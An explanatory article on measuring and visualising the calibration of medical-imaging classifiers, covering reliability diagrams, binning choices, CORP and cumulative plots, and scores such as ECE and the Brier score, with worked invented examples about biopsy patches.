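# Calibration and reliability diagrams for classifier confidence in medical imaging

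## What does it mean for a classifier's confidence to be calibrated?

A classifier is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted outcomes occur. In medical imaging, the classifier is usually a neural network that assigns a diagnosis, with a probability, to a scan, skin photograph or digitised tissue slide. If a calibrated classifier gives many patients a 70% probability of cancer, about 70% of them have cancer. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability, so any mismatch appears as a departure from the diagonal. Meteorologists developed much of this method for rain forecasts, decades before anyone applied it to deep networks. Calibration matters in medicine because the choice to biopsy, treat or wait depends on how likely a disease is, and sometimes a small probability is enough to act on.

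A classifier's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the classifier is right. For example, a classifier might label a group of biopsy images "malignant" with a confidence of 0.90. If the final diagnoses show that 90 in every 100 of those images are malignant, the confidence is calibrated for that group. If only 70 are, the classifier is overconfident, meaning that its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. The 0.90 can be tested only across a group because each biopsy is either malignant or not, so the confidence differs from any single outcome by 0.10 or 0.90. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) notes that only a probability of 0 or 1 can exactly match the outcome of a single case.

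That check does not require knowing the "true" probability of cancer in this particular patient. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid counted this as an advantage. Writing about weather forecasts, Dawid doubted that the "true" probability of rain on a given day was a practically meaningful idea, and noted that calibration does not depend on it.

### From raw scores to probabilities

A neural network's last layer produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. With two classes, the sigmoid function turns the logit z into a probability:

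σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With two classes, the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a logit of 2.2 gives odds of about 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. With more than two classes, the network produces one logit per class, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose the logits are 0 for benign, 1 for atypical and 3 for malignant. The exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are roughly 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

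Both functions always output values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 across the classes, so the outputs look like probabilities. Neither function uses patient counts, so any match with real frequencies has to come from training.

Training encourages calibration. Developers usually train a network to minimise log loss, which for each training image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But a network trains on a finite set of images, and a large network can fit that set completely.

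Training can make a network overconfident. Suppose a network classifies every training image correctly, with confidence 0.90 each time. Doubling all the logits squares the odds, from 9 to 1 up to 81 to 1, which raises confidence to 0.988 and lowers the loss per training image from 0.105 to 0.012 without changing any answers. If the same network is right nine times in ten on new patients, the doubling raises its average loss on them from 0.33 to 0.45, because the loss on each error rises from 2.3 to 4.4. Training still favors the doubling because it uses only the loss on the training images.

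Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in a 110-layer network that they trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the log loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved. They do not claim to have established the cause, and overfitting is probably not the full explanation. Lane describes a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is inherently overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

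### Two definitions of calibration

The positive-class probability is the probability a model gives to one named outcome, such as malignancy. Write Y = 1 for a malignant case and p̂ for the model's probability of malignancy. The model is calibrated for malignancy if

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

In words: among the cases that received the number p, the fraction p are malignant.

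Top-label confidence is the probability a model gives to whichever class it ranks first. Guo and colleagues define calibration in these terms. With Ŷ for the top-ranked class, P̂ for the probability attached to it and Y now for the correct class, the condition is

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

This condition concerns whether the answer is right, whatever the answer was. The two definitions can disagree about the same model, even with only two classes. Consider 200 slides:

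| Probability of malignancy | Slides | Actually malignant | Top-ranked class | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 80 | malignant | 80 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0 | benign | 100 |

The top-label confidence is 0.90 on every slide, since a 0.10 chance of malignancy is a 0.90 chance of benign tissue. The model is right on 180 of the 200 slides, or 90%, so its top-label calibration is perfect. But it overstates the risk of cancer by 0.10 in both groups, which makes it overconfident when it answers "malignant" and underconfident when it answers "benign". These errors cancel when the two groups are pooled.

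Lane describes top-label calibration as the more common notion when there are several classes, and lists two stricter ones. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to match that class's frequency, which stops errors in different classes from cancelling. Full multiclass calibration requires the entire list of probabilities to be calibrated jointly. The stricter versions matter when the important diagnosis is not the most likely one. If a skin classifier returns "mole 0.85, melanoma 0.12", a dermatologist will want to act on the 0.12, but top-label calibration covers only the 0.85.

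Researchers use "confidence" for both quantities, sometimes within one paper. Guo and colleagues, for example, define calibration by the top label and then switch to the positive-class probability when they discuss two-class problems. It helps to check which quantity each study uses before comparing their figures.

Nobody can verify either condition exactly, because the probabilities vary continuously and a test set may hold no two images with the same score. Researchers therefore group cases with similar scores, which is the first step in making a reliability diagram.

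### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model's scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means no better than chance.

A model can have either property without the other. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer.

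Model A assigns a cancer probability of 0.04 to every patient with cancer and 0.01 to everyone else. Its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities are badly wrong, since everyone in the 0.04 group has cancer.

Model B gives all 1,000 patients a 0.10 probability of cancer. It is perfectly calibrated because 10% of them have cancer, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it doesn't help decide whom to examine first. Dawid similarly observes that a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but that this alone doesn't make the forecasts good.

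AUROC cannot detect Model A's fault because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so halving every probability a model produces does not change its AUROC. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, warns that two models with nearly identical curves can differ sharply in calibration. It adds that surveys of machine-learning prediction models across medicine have repeatedly found calibration to be the performance measure that studies most often omit.

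### Why frequencies matter for decisions

Go one step back in the clinic, to a model that reads a scan and helps a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy at all. Two mistakes are possible. A needless biopsy (a false positive) has cost C_FP, and a missed cancer (a false negative) has cost C_FN. The costs need not be money, and correct decisions count as costing nothing. If the probability of cancer is p, a biopsy has expected cost (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the patient alone has expected cost p × C_FN. The biopsy is the better choice when its expected cost is the smaller one, which rearranges to

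p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is justified when the probability of cancer is above 1/20, or 5%. A 50% threshold is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be optimal to act as if one class were true even when another is more probable. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

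Doctors can set such ratios without assigning a value to finding a cancer. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, suggest asking how many biopsies a urologist would do to find one high-grade prostate cancer. An answer of 10 means nine needless biopsies per cancer found, which gives a harm ratio of 9 to 1 and a threshold of 10%. An answer of 20 gives a ratio of 19 to 1 and a threshold of 5%.

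At the 5% threshold, Model A leads to no biopsies because its confidence never exceeds 0.04, so doctors miss all 100 cancers. If a needless biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 19, as the threshold implies, the total harm is 1,900. With Model B, everyone gets a biopsy, which finds every cancer but includes 900 needless procedures, for a total harm of 900. Using Model A therefore does more than twice as much harm, even though it ranks patients perfectly and Model B cannot tell any two apart.

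Moving Model A's cut-off to 0.02 would make every decision correct without calibrating its scores. Elkan recommends something similar for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type of model that tends to rank cases well but give extreme probabilities. He suggests finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired threshold. This works for one decision with one fixed set of costs, but thresholds differ between people. The urologist whom Vickers and colleagues use as an illustration has a personal threshold of about 10%, can imagine colleagues acting at 6% or 7%, and expects some older patients to hold out for 15%. They could all apply their own thresholds to the same calibrated probability, whereas a cut-off tuned for one of them would leave the others to go back to the data to find their own.

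Milder distortions than Model A's also lead to worse decisions if they move predictions across the biopsy threshold. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans that look alike to the model, 80 of them have cancer, and the model gives each patient 0.03 when the right figure is 0.08. At a 5% threshold, none of them gets a biopsy. That threshold treats a missed cancer as being as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies, so the 80 missed cancers are equivalent to 80 × 19 = 1,520 unnecessary biopsies, compared with 920 if everyone had a biopsy. Giving a patient 0.95 when 0.90 is right is an error of the same size, but it changes nothing because the patient gets a biopsy either way. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate model with an AUROC of 0.822. Slight miscalibration makes it worse than taking a biopsy from every man, but only at very low thresholds. They would still recommend the model, on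 the assumption that no urologist routinely takes a biopsy from a man whose risk is under 5%.

### Origins in weather forecasting

The question is much older than neural networks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to score forecasters at the US Weather Bureau that would not tempt them to state anything other than what they believed. The result, now called the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome. Brier's example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scores 0.19, where lower is better, against 0.42 for someone who says 30% every time. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the worst possible score was 2; the usual two-outcome version today counts one of them and halves these figures.)

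Brier also grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group with how often it rained. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts between 0.80 and 1.00, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Brier added that matching the observed frequencies does not by itself make forecasts useful, since the most useful ones are close to 0 or 1.

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported that American weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Dawid then gave the definition that textbooks still repeat, in which, over the long run, it rains on 30% of the occasions when the forecast is 30%. Dawid also described the plot of observed proportion against forecast, where the diagonal marks good calibration. Dawid's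 main result, which is awkward for probability theorists, was that a forecaster who has consistent beliefs and learns each day's outcome before the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated, whatever the record shows.

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this no longer held for deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.05 for a five-layer network of an older design and about 0.17 for a more accurate 110-layer network. Their paper set off the current wave of work on calibration, but its finding has not held for every later design. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021) found that the most recent image models at the time were among the best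 calibrated.

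## How is a reliability diagram drawn and read?

A reliability diagram is drawn from cases that the model never trained on, each with a predicted probability and a final diagnosis. The cases are sorted into bins by predicted probability, and each bin becomes one point on the diagram. The horizontal axis shows the average prediction in the bin, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of its cases that proved positive. If predictions matched observed frequencies, every point would lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

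In an invented example, a model gives a probability of malignancy to each of 200 biopsy patches (small squares cut from digitised tissue slides), each from a different patient. Five equal-width bins cover the probability scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted probability | Patches | Mean prediction | Malignant | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 80 | 0.08 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
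| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The point at 0.08 is almost on the diagonal, and the other four are below it by 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15. A point below the diagonal means that cancer was less common than the model predicted, so this model is about right on the patches it scores as low-risk and overstates the risk everywhere above 0.2. For example, only half of the patches it scored at around 0.70 were malignant.

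Some authors plot each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the average prediction. Lane advises against this because predictions may bunch at one end of a bin. In the example, using the middle would move the lowest point from 0.08 to 0.10, exactly onto the diagonal, and the highest from 0.95 to 0.90, which would hide a third of its distance from the diagonal.

### How much of a gap could be chance?

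Twenty patches give only a rough estimate of a frequency, so each point needs an interval around it. The table uses the Wilson score interval, as does the US Food and Drug Administration software package described in *Calzone* (Fan, Pennello and colleagues, 2025). For a bin of n cases, the interval contains every true frequency f within 1.96 standard errors of the observed frequency, where the standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n).

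The largest gap in the diagram could be due to chance. It is in the bin with 10 malignant patches out of 20, where the observed frequency is 0.50 and the predicted frequency is 0.70. If the true frequency were 0.70, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.102, and 1.96 times that is 0.201. The observed frequency is 0.200 away, so its 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.70 just reaches the diagonal. In the top bin, 40 malignant patches out of 50 give an interval of 0.67 to 0.89, which excludes the predicted 0.95. This gap is smaller but less likely to be due to chance, because the bin has more patches and frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less.

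Checking each interval separately can also miss a pattern. The intervals for the three middle bins all include the diagonal, but all three points are below it. Based on the model's confidence scores, 33 of the 70 patches in these bins should have been malignant, but only 23 were. If the model were calibrated, the standard deviation of that count would be about 4, so a shortfall of 10 is unlikely to be chance.

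Readers can also easily mistake chance variation for miscalibration. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty, so for a perfectly calibrated model with five bins, there is a roughly 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one interval will miss the diagonal.

Aminy, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based classification of aggressive and malignant renal tumors*, calculated intervals with the bootstrap instead of a formula. Their models classified kidney tumours from CT scans and clinical data for 448 patients. In each of ten equal-width bins, they redrew the bin's diagnoses at random, with replacement, 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting frequencies. This method fails when the frequency in a bin is 0 or 1. If all ten patients in a bin have cancer, every redraw gives 100% and the interval has no width, whereas the Wilson interval for 10 out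 of 10 runs from 0.72 to 1. Aminy and colleagues judged their models generally well calibrated, partly based on these plots. But 448 patients in ten bins averages about 45 per bin, and at a frequency of 0.50 the Wilson interval for 45 patients runs from 0.36 to 0.64, so a plot of that size can easily miss an error of 0.10.

The interval can also be drawn around the diagonal. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019), Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues draw these "consistency bars", an idea they credit to Bröcker and Smith's 2007 work on weather forecasts. The bars show how far a calibrated model's points would stray from the diagonal by chance. If the 50 patches in the top bin each had a 0.95 chance of malignancy, the number of malignant ones would nearly always be between 44 and 50, so the bar runs from 0.88 to 1, and the observed 0.80 is well below it.

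All of these intervals assume independent cases. If the 200 patches had come from 20 patients, ten patches each, the model would tend to be right or wrong about a whole tumour at once, and the intervals would be too narrow.

### Why the histogram belongs under the plot

The points do not show how many cases each one represents, so two models with the same points can have different average errors. If 120 of the 200 patches were in the lowest bin and 20 in each of the others, the average gap between prediction and frequency across all patches would be 0.07. If the 120 were in the highest bin instead, the same five points would give an average gap of 0.14.

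A histogram under the plot shows how many predictions fall in each bin. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrate*, criticize most modern reliability diagrams for leaving out bin sizes, and they mention scaling each marker to its bin size as another remedy. Some newer designs vary the thickness of the curve with the number of predictions. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends laying a separate density curve over the plot, because thickness alone makes it hard to compare two ways of recalibrating a model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses two histograms, one for correct answers and one for mistakes, so a reader can see whether the mistakes came with high confidence.

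The histogram also shows whether a model is useful. Model B in the previous section, which predicted a 0.10 risk for everyone, would have one point, exactly on the diagonal, and one bar in its histogram.

### Common shapes

Most faults produce one of a few shapes, which differ between a plot of the positive-class probability and a plot of top-label confidence.

| Fault | Positive-class plot | Top-label plot |
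|---|---|---|
| Probabilities too extreme (overconfident) | Above the diagonal at low predictions, below it at high ones | Below the diagonal |
| Probabilities too cautious (underconfident) | Below the diagonal at low predictions, above it at high ones | Above the diagonal |
| Risk overstated throughout (shifted) | Below the diagonal everywhere | Errors partly cancel |
| Risk understated throughout (shifted) | Above the diagonal everywhere | Errors partly cancel |

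The invented model has two of these faults. Its probabilities are too extreme, so its lowest point is slightly above the diagonal and its high points are below it. It also overstates risk overall, with an average prediction of 0.43 when 71 of the 200 patches (0.36) are malignant.

A top-label plot of the same 200 patches looks much better. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the predicted class and starts at 0.5, because the more likely of two classes has at least half the probability. The vertical axis shows the fraction of predictions that were correct. A patch with a 0.30 probability of malignancy becomes a benign prediction with confidence 0.70, so it is grouped with the patches predicted malignant with confidence 0.70. In this group, 24 of the 30 benign predictions and 10 of the 20 malignant predictions were correct. The combined accuracy is 34 out of 50, or 0.68, which is close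 to the diagonal.

The top bin contains 80 benign and 50 malignant predictions, with an average confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.86. Suppose the middle bin contains ten patches that scored just under 0.5, three of them malignant, and ten that scored just over 0.5, four of them malignant. The model was then right on 7 + 4 = 11 of the 20, an accuracy of 0.55, which matches its average confidence.

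The top-label plot shows a mildly overconfident model that is miscalibrated only in its highest-confidence answers. The positive-class plot shows that the model overstates the risk of cancer by 0.20 for patients scored near 0.70. The top-label plot hides this error by pooling those patients with the ones scored near 0.30. For a decision about one disease, the positive-class plot is the better choice, but machine-learning papers often print the top-label plot. *Socrates Loss* (2026), for example, still uses the top-label diagram with equal-width bins that Guo and colleagues made popular in 2017.

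### How the choice of bins changes the picture

With equal-width bins, some points may be based on very few cases. The usual alternative is equal-count bins, which divide the cases, sorted by confidence, into groups of the same size. Splitting the 200 patches into five groups of 40 requires inventing a little more detail about where patches fall inside the old bins, but the patches and the model stay the same.

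| Patches, in order of prediction | Mean prediction | Malignant | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| 41 to 80 | 0.13 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.29 |
| 81 to 120 | 0.34 | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| 121 to 160 | 0.71 | 21 | 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| 161 to 200 | 0.97 | 33 | 0.83 | 0.68 to 0.91 |

The gap near 0.70 now looks real, since the interval stops at 0.67, whereas with equal-width bins it just reached the diagonal. There are also two points in the low range, where the prediction is most likely to affect the decision to biopsy. However, the fourth group stretches from just above 0.5 to almost 0.9, so its single point averages patches with very different predicted probabilities, and no point on the plot describes predictions near 0.5.

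The choice between equal-count and equal-width bins can change whether a model appears calibrated. Xenopoulos and colleagues plot one model both ways, and it looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but miscalibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins. They also point out that opposite errors within a bin can cancel, so a point on the diagonal does not guarantee that the predictions in that bin are good.

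The number of bins matters too. With few bins, local calibration errors average out, and with many bins, each point is noisy. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2020) drew diagrams for one season of daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The diagrams differed drastically, and the ten-bin version had a sharp spike near 0.25 that was probably an artefact of a sparsely filled bin. A simple check is to redraw a diagram with several bin counts and distrust any feature that appears in only some of the versions.

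A kernel-smoothed diagram replaces the bins with a curve whose height at each prediction is a weighted average of nearby outcomes, with closer cases counting for more. Smoothing still requires choosing a width for this averaging, which *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* sets at 0.05.

### The CORP diagram

Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed a diagram that lets the data set the bins, on one assumption: as the prediction rises, the true frequency never falls. They call it CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm performs isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. (Isotonic regression can also serve to correct a model's probabilities.)

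It is simple enough to do by hand. Here are eight invented patches in order of prediction, with 1 for malignant and 0 for benign:

| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted frequency | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm starts with each patch as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher frequency than the group to its right, the algorithm merges them and takes the average over their patches. The patch at 0.2 has frequency 1 and the patch at 0.3 has frequency 0, so they merge at 0.5. The patch at 0.4 has frequency 0, which is below 0.5, so it joins them and the average drops to 0.33. The patches at 0.6 and 0.7 merge at 0.5 in the same way. The frequencies now rise from left to right, so the algorithm stops.

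The CORP diagram plots the fitted frequency against the original prediction. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the observed frequency in that bin, so the diagram is read like an ordinary one. Nobody has to choose the number or edges of the bins, and two people with the same data get the same diagram. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) adds that the method still works when every case has a different score. Without grouping or a constraint, each case would then be its own bin, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1.

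CORP's assumption that the true curve never falls as the score rises is mild for most classifiers, but it can fail. Suppose a scanner artefact led the model to give its highest scores to a handful of benign slides. The true curve would drop at the right-hand end, but CORP would draw a flat stretch there. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) therefore treats long flat stretches as a warning sign.

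Dimitriadis and colleagues add a consistency band around the diagonal. They assume that the model's probabilities are right, draw a random outcome for every case from its own probability, and fit the CORP curve to these simulated outcomes. They repeat this many times and shade the range that holds the middle 90% of the curves at each predicted probability. Where the real curve leaves the shaded area, chance is a poor explanation for its distance from the diagonal. A confidence band is centred on the fitted curve and shows where the true curve could plausibly be. Dimitriadis and colleagues use consistency bands by default, because the usual question is whether a calibrated model could have produced the observed departure from the diagonal.

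Such a band holds at each prediction separately, so a curve has more than a 10% chance of leaving it somewhere. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) constructed a confidence band that covers the whole true curve with a stated probability, assuming only that the curve never falls. They count the positives in every run of neighbouring cases, put exact binomial limits on each count, and widen the limits to allow for the number of runs. The band needs at least 5,000 cases to be usefully narrow, more than ten times the size of the kidney study.

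With a large enough sample, almost any real model fails a significance test of perfect calibration, but the confidence band on a reliability diagram can still show how large the miscalibration might be. In an application to predicting low birth weight, the widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test clearly rejected a model, although the diagonal was inside the band everywhere. Magnifying the region below 10%, where most of the important predictions were, showed that any error there had to be small, which is more useful for a doctor to know than that the error is not exactly zero.

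### Cumulative plots

A different way to avoid bins is to add up the errors from the lowest prediction to the highest. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, sorts the n cases by prediction and plots, for each k from 1 to n,

C(k) = (1/n) × the sum of (outcome − prediction) over the first k cases.

The horizontal axis is k/n, the fraction of cases included so far. For a calibrated model, the curve fluctuates around zero. Miscalibration appears as a slope, which over any range of cases equals the observed frequency minus the average prediction.

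For the 200 patches, the curve is at +0.008 after the first 80 patches, −0.007 after 110, −0.022 after 130, −0.042 after 150 and −0.080 at the end. The last 50 patches take up a quarter of the axis, and the curve falls by 0.038 over them, a slope of −0.15. This matches the gap between 0.95 and 0.80 in the binned diagram. The height of the curve at a given patch does not measure the gap there, because it also includes the differences from all patches with lower predictions.

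Tygert puts a triangle at the left edge of the plot to show how much movement chance could produce. Its height is √(Σ p̂(1 − p̂))/n, where p̂ is each case's predicted probability. For the 200 patches, the height is about 0.024, and the final drop is more than three times that. Random walks often seem to drift for short periods, so Tygert advises trusting only long, steep slopes.

In simulations with 10,000 and 1,000 cases, Tygert found that binned and cumulative plots both worked well in the simplest setting. With 100 cases, the binned plots became hard to trust, while the cumulative plot still showed about the right error at predictions below 0.2 and above 0.8, and showed that there was too little data in between. Tygert called the advantage mild in those examples and thought the choice might be a matter of personal preference. But in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*,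 Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), including Tygert, recommended cumulative methods as standard practice.

Dimitriadis and colleagues object that cumulative quantities are hard to interpret, which is a fair objection for clinical readers. A reader can see directly from a binned or CORP diagram that half of the patches scored near 0.70 were malignant, but would have to estimate a slope and do some arithmetic to get this from a cumulative plot. The cumulative plot makes more sense for an audit, where the person drawing the diagram may have an interest in the result and should not choose the bins. Lane makes a similar argument about checking compliance with regulations.

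### More than two classes

With two classes, one positive-class plot is enough, because the plot for "benign" has the same information as the plot for "malignant", rotated by half a turn about its centre. With three or more classes, the usual approach is to draw one plot per class, treating that class as positive and all the others as negative.

Sometimes the clinical question reduces the number of plots. The kidney tumour models sorted tumours into benign, malignant but slow-growing, and malignant and aggressive. Aminy and colleagues drew two plots for each model, one for each of the yes-or-no questions that guide treatment, which are whether the tumour is malignant and whether it is aggressive. For malignancy they used 1 minus the probability of "benign", and for aggressiveness they used the probability of the aggressive class.

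Reliability diagrams are less informative for rare classes. If a skin model sees 1,000 lesions and 30 are melanomas, most of its melanoma probabilities will be close to zero, and five equal-width bins may put nearly every lesion into the lowest one. Equal-count bins or a magnified view of the low range make the plot more useful, but they can't make up for having only 30 melanomas. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) plots 310 validation cases with one panel per class, using adaptive bins and a smoothed curve. The rarest class shows the clearest improvement after correction, but its curve is also the one that a few cases can move most.

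A model can have a perfect reliability diagram for every class and still be wrong in a way that matters. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give a three-class example, adapted here to tissue types. The model gives one group of patches probabilities of 10% for malignant, 30% for benign and 60% for atypical, and 20% of these patches are malignant. It gives an equally large group 10% for malignant, 60% for benign and 30% for atypical, and none of these are malignant. Across both groups, 10% of the patches are malignant, so the point on the malignancy plot lies exactly on the diagonal. The same is true for every class and every score in the example, and the top-label plot is perfect too. But a doctor who orders further tests only when the probability of malignancy is at least 15% would test neither group and would miss every cancer in the first.

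Vaicenavicius and colleagues show such errors on a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and each point inside represents a combination of probabilities for the three classes. They divide the triangle into bins and draw an arrow in each one from the average prediction to the observed frequencies. Short arrows mean good calibration, and arrows that all point towards one corner mean that the model gives that class too little probability. They had to combine the classes of a ten-class image set into three groups before they could plot it this way.

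Lane redrew one of these diagrams with 25 bins and found it moderately easy to read, but warned that more bins or a badly calibrated model would produce a tangle of arrows. The method can handle at most four classes, which are plotted in a tetrahedron, and the bins quickly run short of data. Dividing the 200 biopsy patches among 25 bins would leave an average of eight for each arrow.

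## How far can a single calibration score be trusted?

A paper that compares twenty models can hardly ask its readers to rank twenty reliability diagrams by eye, so researchers condense each diagram into a number. The usual one is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated and observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

The sum runs over the bins, where bin b contains n_b of the N cases, p_b is their average predicted probability, and f_b is the fraction that proved positive. The 200 biopsy patches of the previous section fell into bins of 80, 30, 20, 20 and 50, with gaps between p_b and f_b of 0.02, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15. The weighted average gap is 19.1/200, or 0.096, so the model's probabilities are off by almost 10 percentage points on average.

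The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = max |f_b − p_b|

For the patches, the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any bin between the mean score and the observed frequency, is 0.20, from the bin around 0.70. Lane considers MCE most suitable for safety-critical uses, where the worst case matters, but warns that it is very sensitive to where the bins fall. The largest gap often comes from a bin with few cases. If one bin held a single benign patch scored at 0.85, the MCE would be 0.85.

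The adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses equal-count bins and covers every class. With K classes and R bins per class,

ACE = (1 / (K × R)) × Σ |f_rk − p_rk|,

where the sum runs over all bins r and classes k. As with the diagrams, one class is enough when there are only two, and the five groups of 40 patches give an ACE of 0.097, almost the same as the ECE.

### Scores that need no bins

The Brier score and log loss compare each prediction with its own outcome. With p_i for the predicted probability of case i, and y_i equal to 1 if the case proved positive and 0 if not,

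Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If a patient's risk of cancer is 0.3, for example, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest at q = 0.3.

If each patch takes its bin's average prediction, the example model has a Brier score of 0.161 and a log loss of 0.517. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. Raising the prediction for one benign patch from 0.95 to 0.9999 adds 0.031 to the log loss but only 0.0005 to the Brier score, and raising it to exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. Lane points out that one wrong label in the test set can therefore increase the log loss a lot.

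Neither score measures calibration alone, but the Brier score splits into parts, one of which does. With f for the overall fraction of positive cases (71/200, or 0.355),

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

| Part | Formula | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (n_b/N)(f_b − p_b)² | 0.014 | How far predictions are from observed frequencies (lower is better) |
| Resolution | Σ (n_b/N)(f_b − f)² | 0.081 | How far the groups differ from the overall frequency (higher is better) |
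| Uncertainty | f(1 − f) | 0.229 | How hard the cases are to predict without a model |

The unrounded values give 0.161. Most of the remaining uncertainty does not come from miscalibration, since perfect recalibration of these bins would lower the score only to 0.148.

The decomposition works only when several cases share a prediction, as they do here because of binning. If every case has a different score and so forms its own group, resolution equals uncertainty, the two cancel, and reliability equals the whole Brier score. Binning causes the same problems for the decomposition as it does for ECE.

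### A perfectly calibrated model does not score zero

Chance moves the observed frequency in each bin above or below the true one. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. A bin's observed frequency has a standard error of √(p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b) if the model is calibrated, and the average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors. The average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is therefore about

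√(2/π) × Σ (n_b/N) × √(p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b).

For the 200 patches, this noise floor is 0.043. A calibrated model's ECE would vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the example model's 0.096 is well above what chance would explain, but an ECE of 0.05 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

The floor, meaning the expected calibration error (ECE) that a perfectly calibrated model would still show by chance, grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The formula comes from *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on fitting scientific simulators. In its test with 1,000 cases, going from 5 bins to 50 raised the measured ECE from 0.025 to 0.059. This isn't evidence of a worse model, because the floor rose by about as much, from 0.019 to 0.056.

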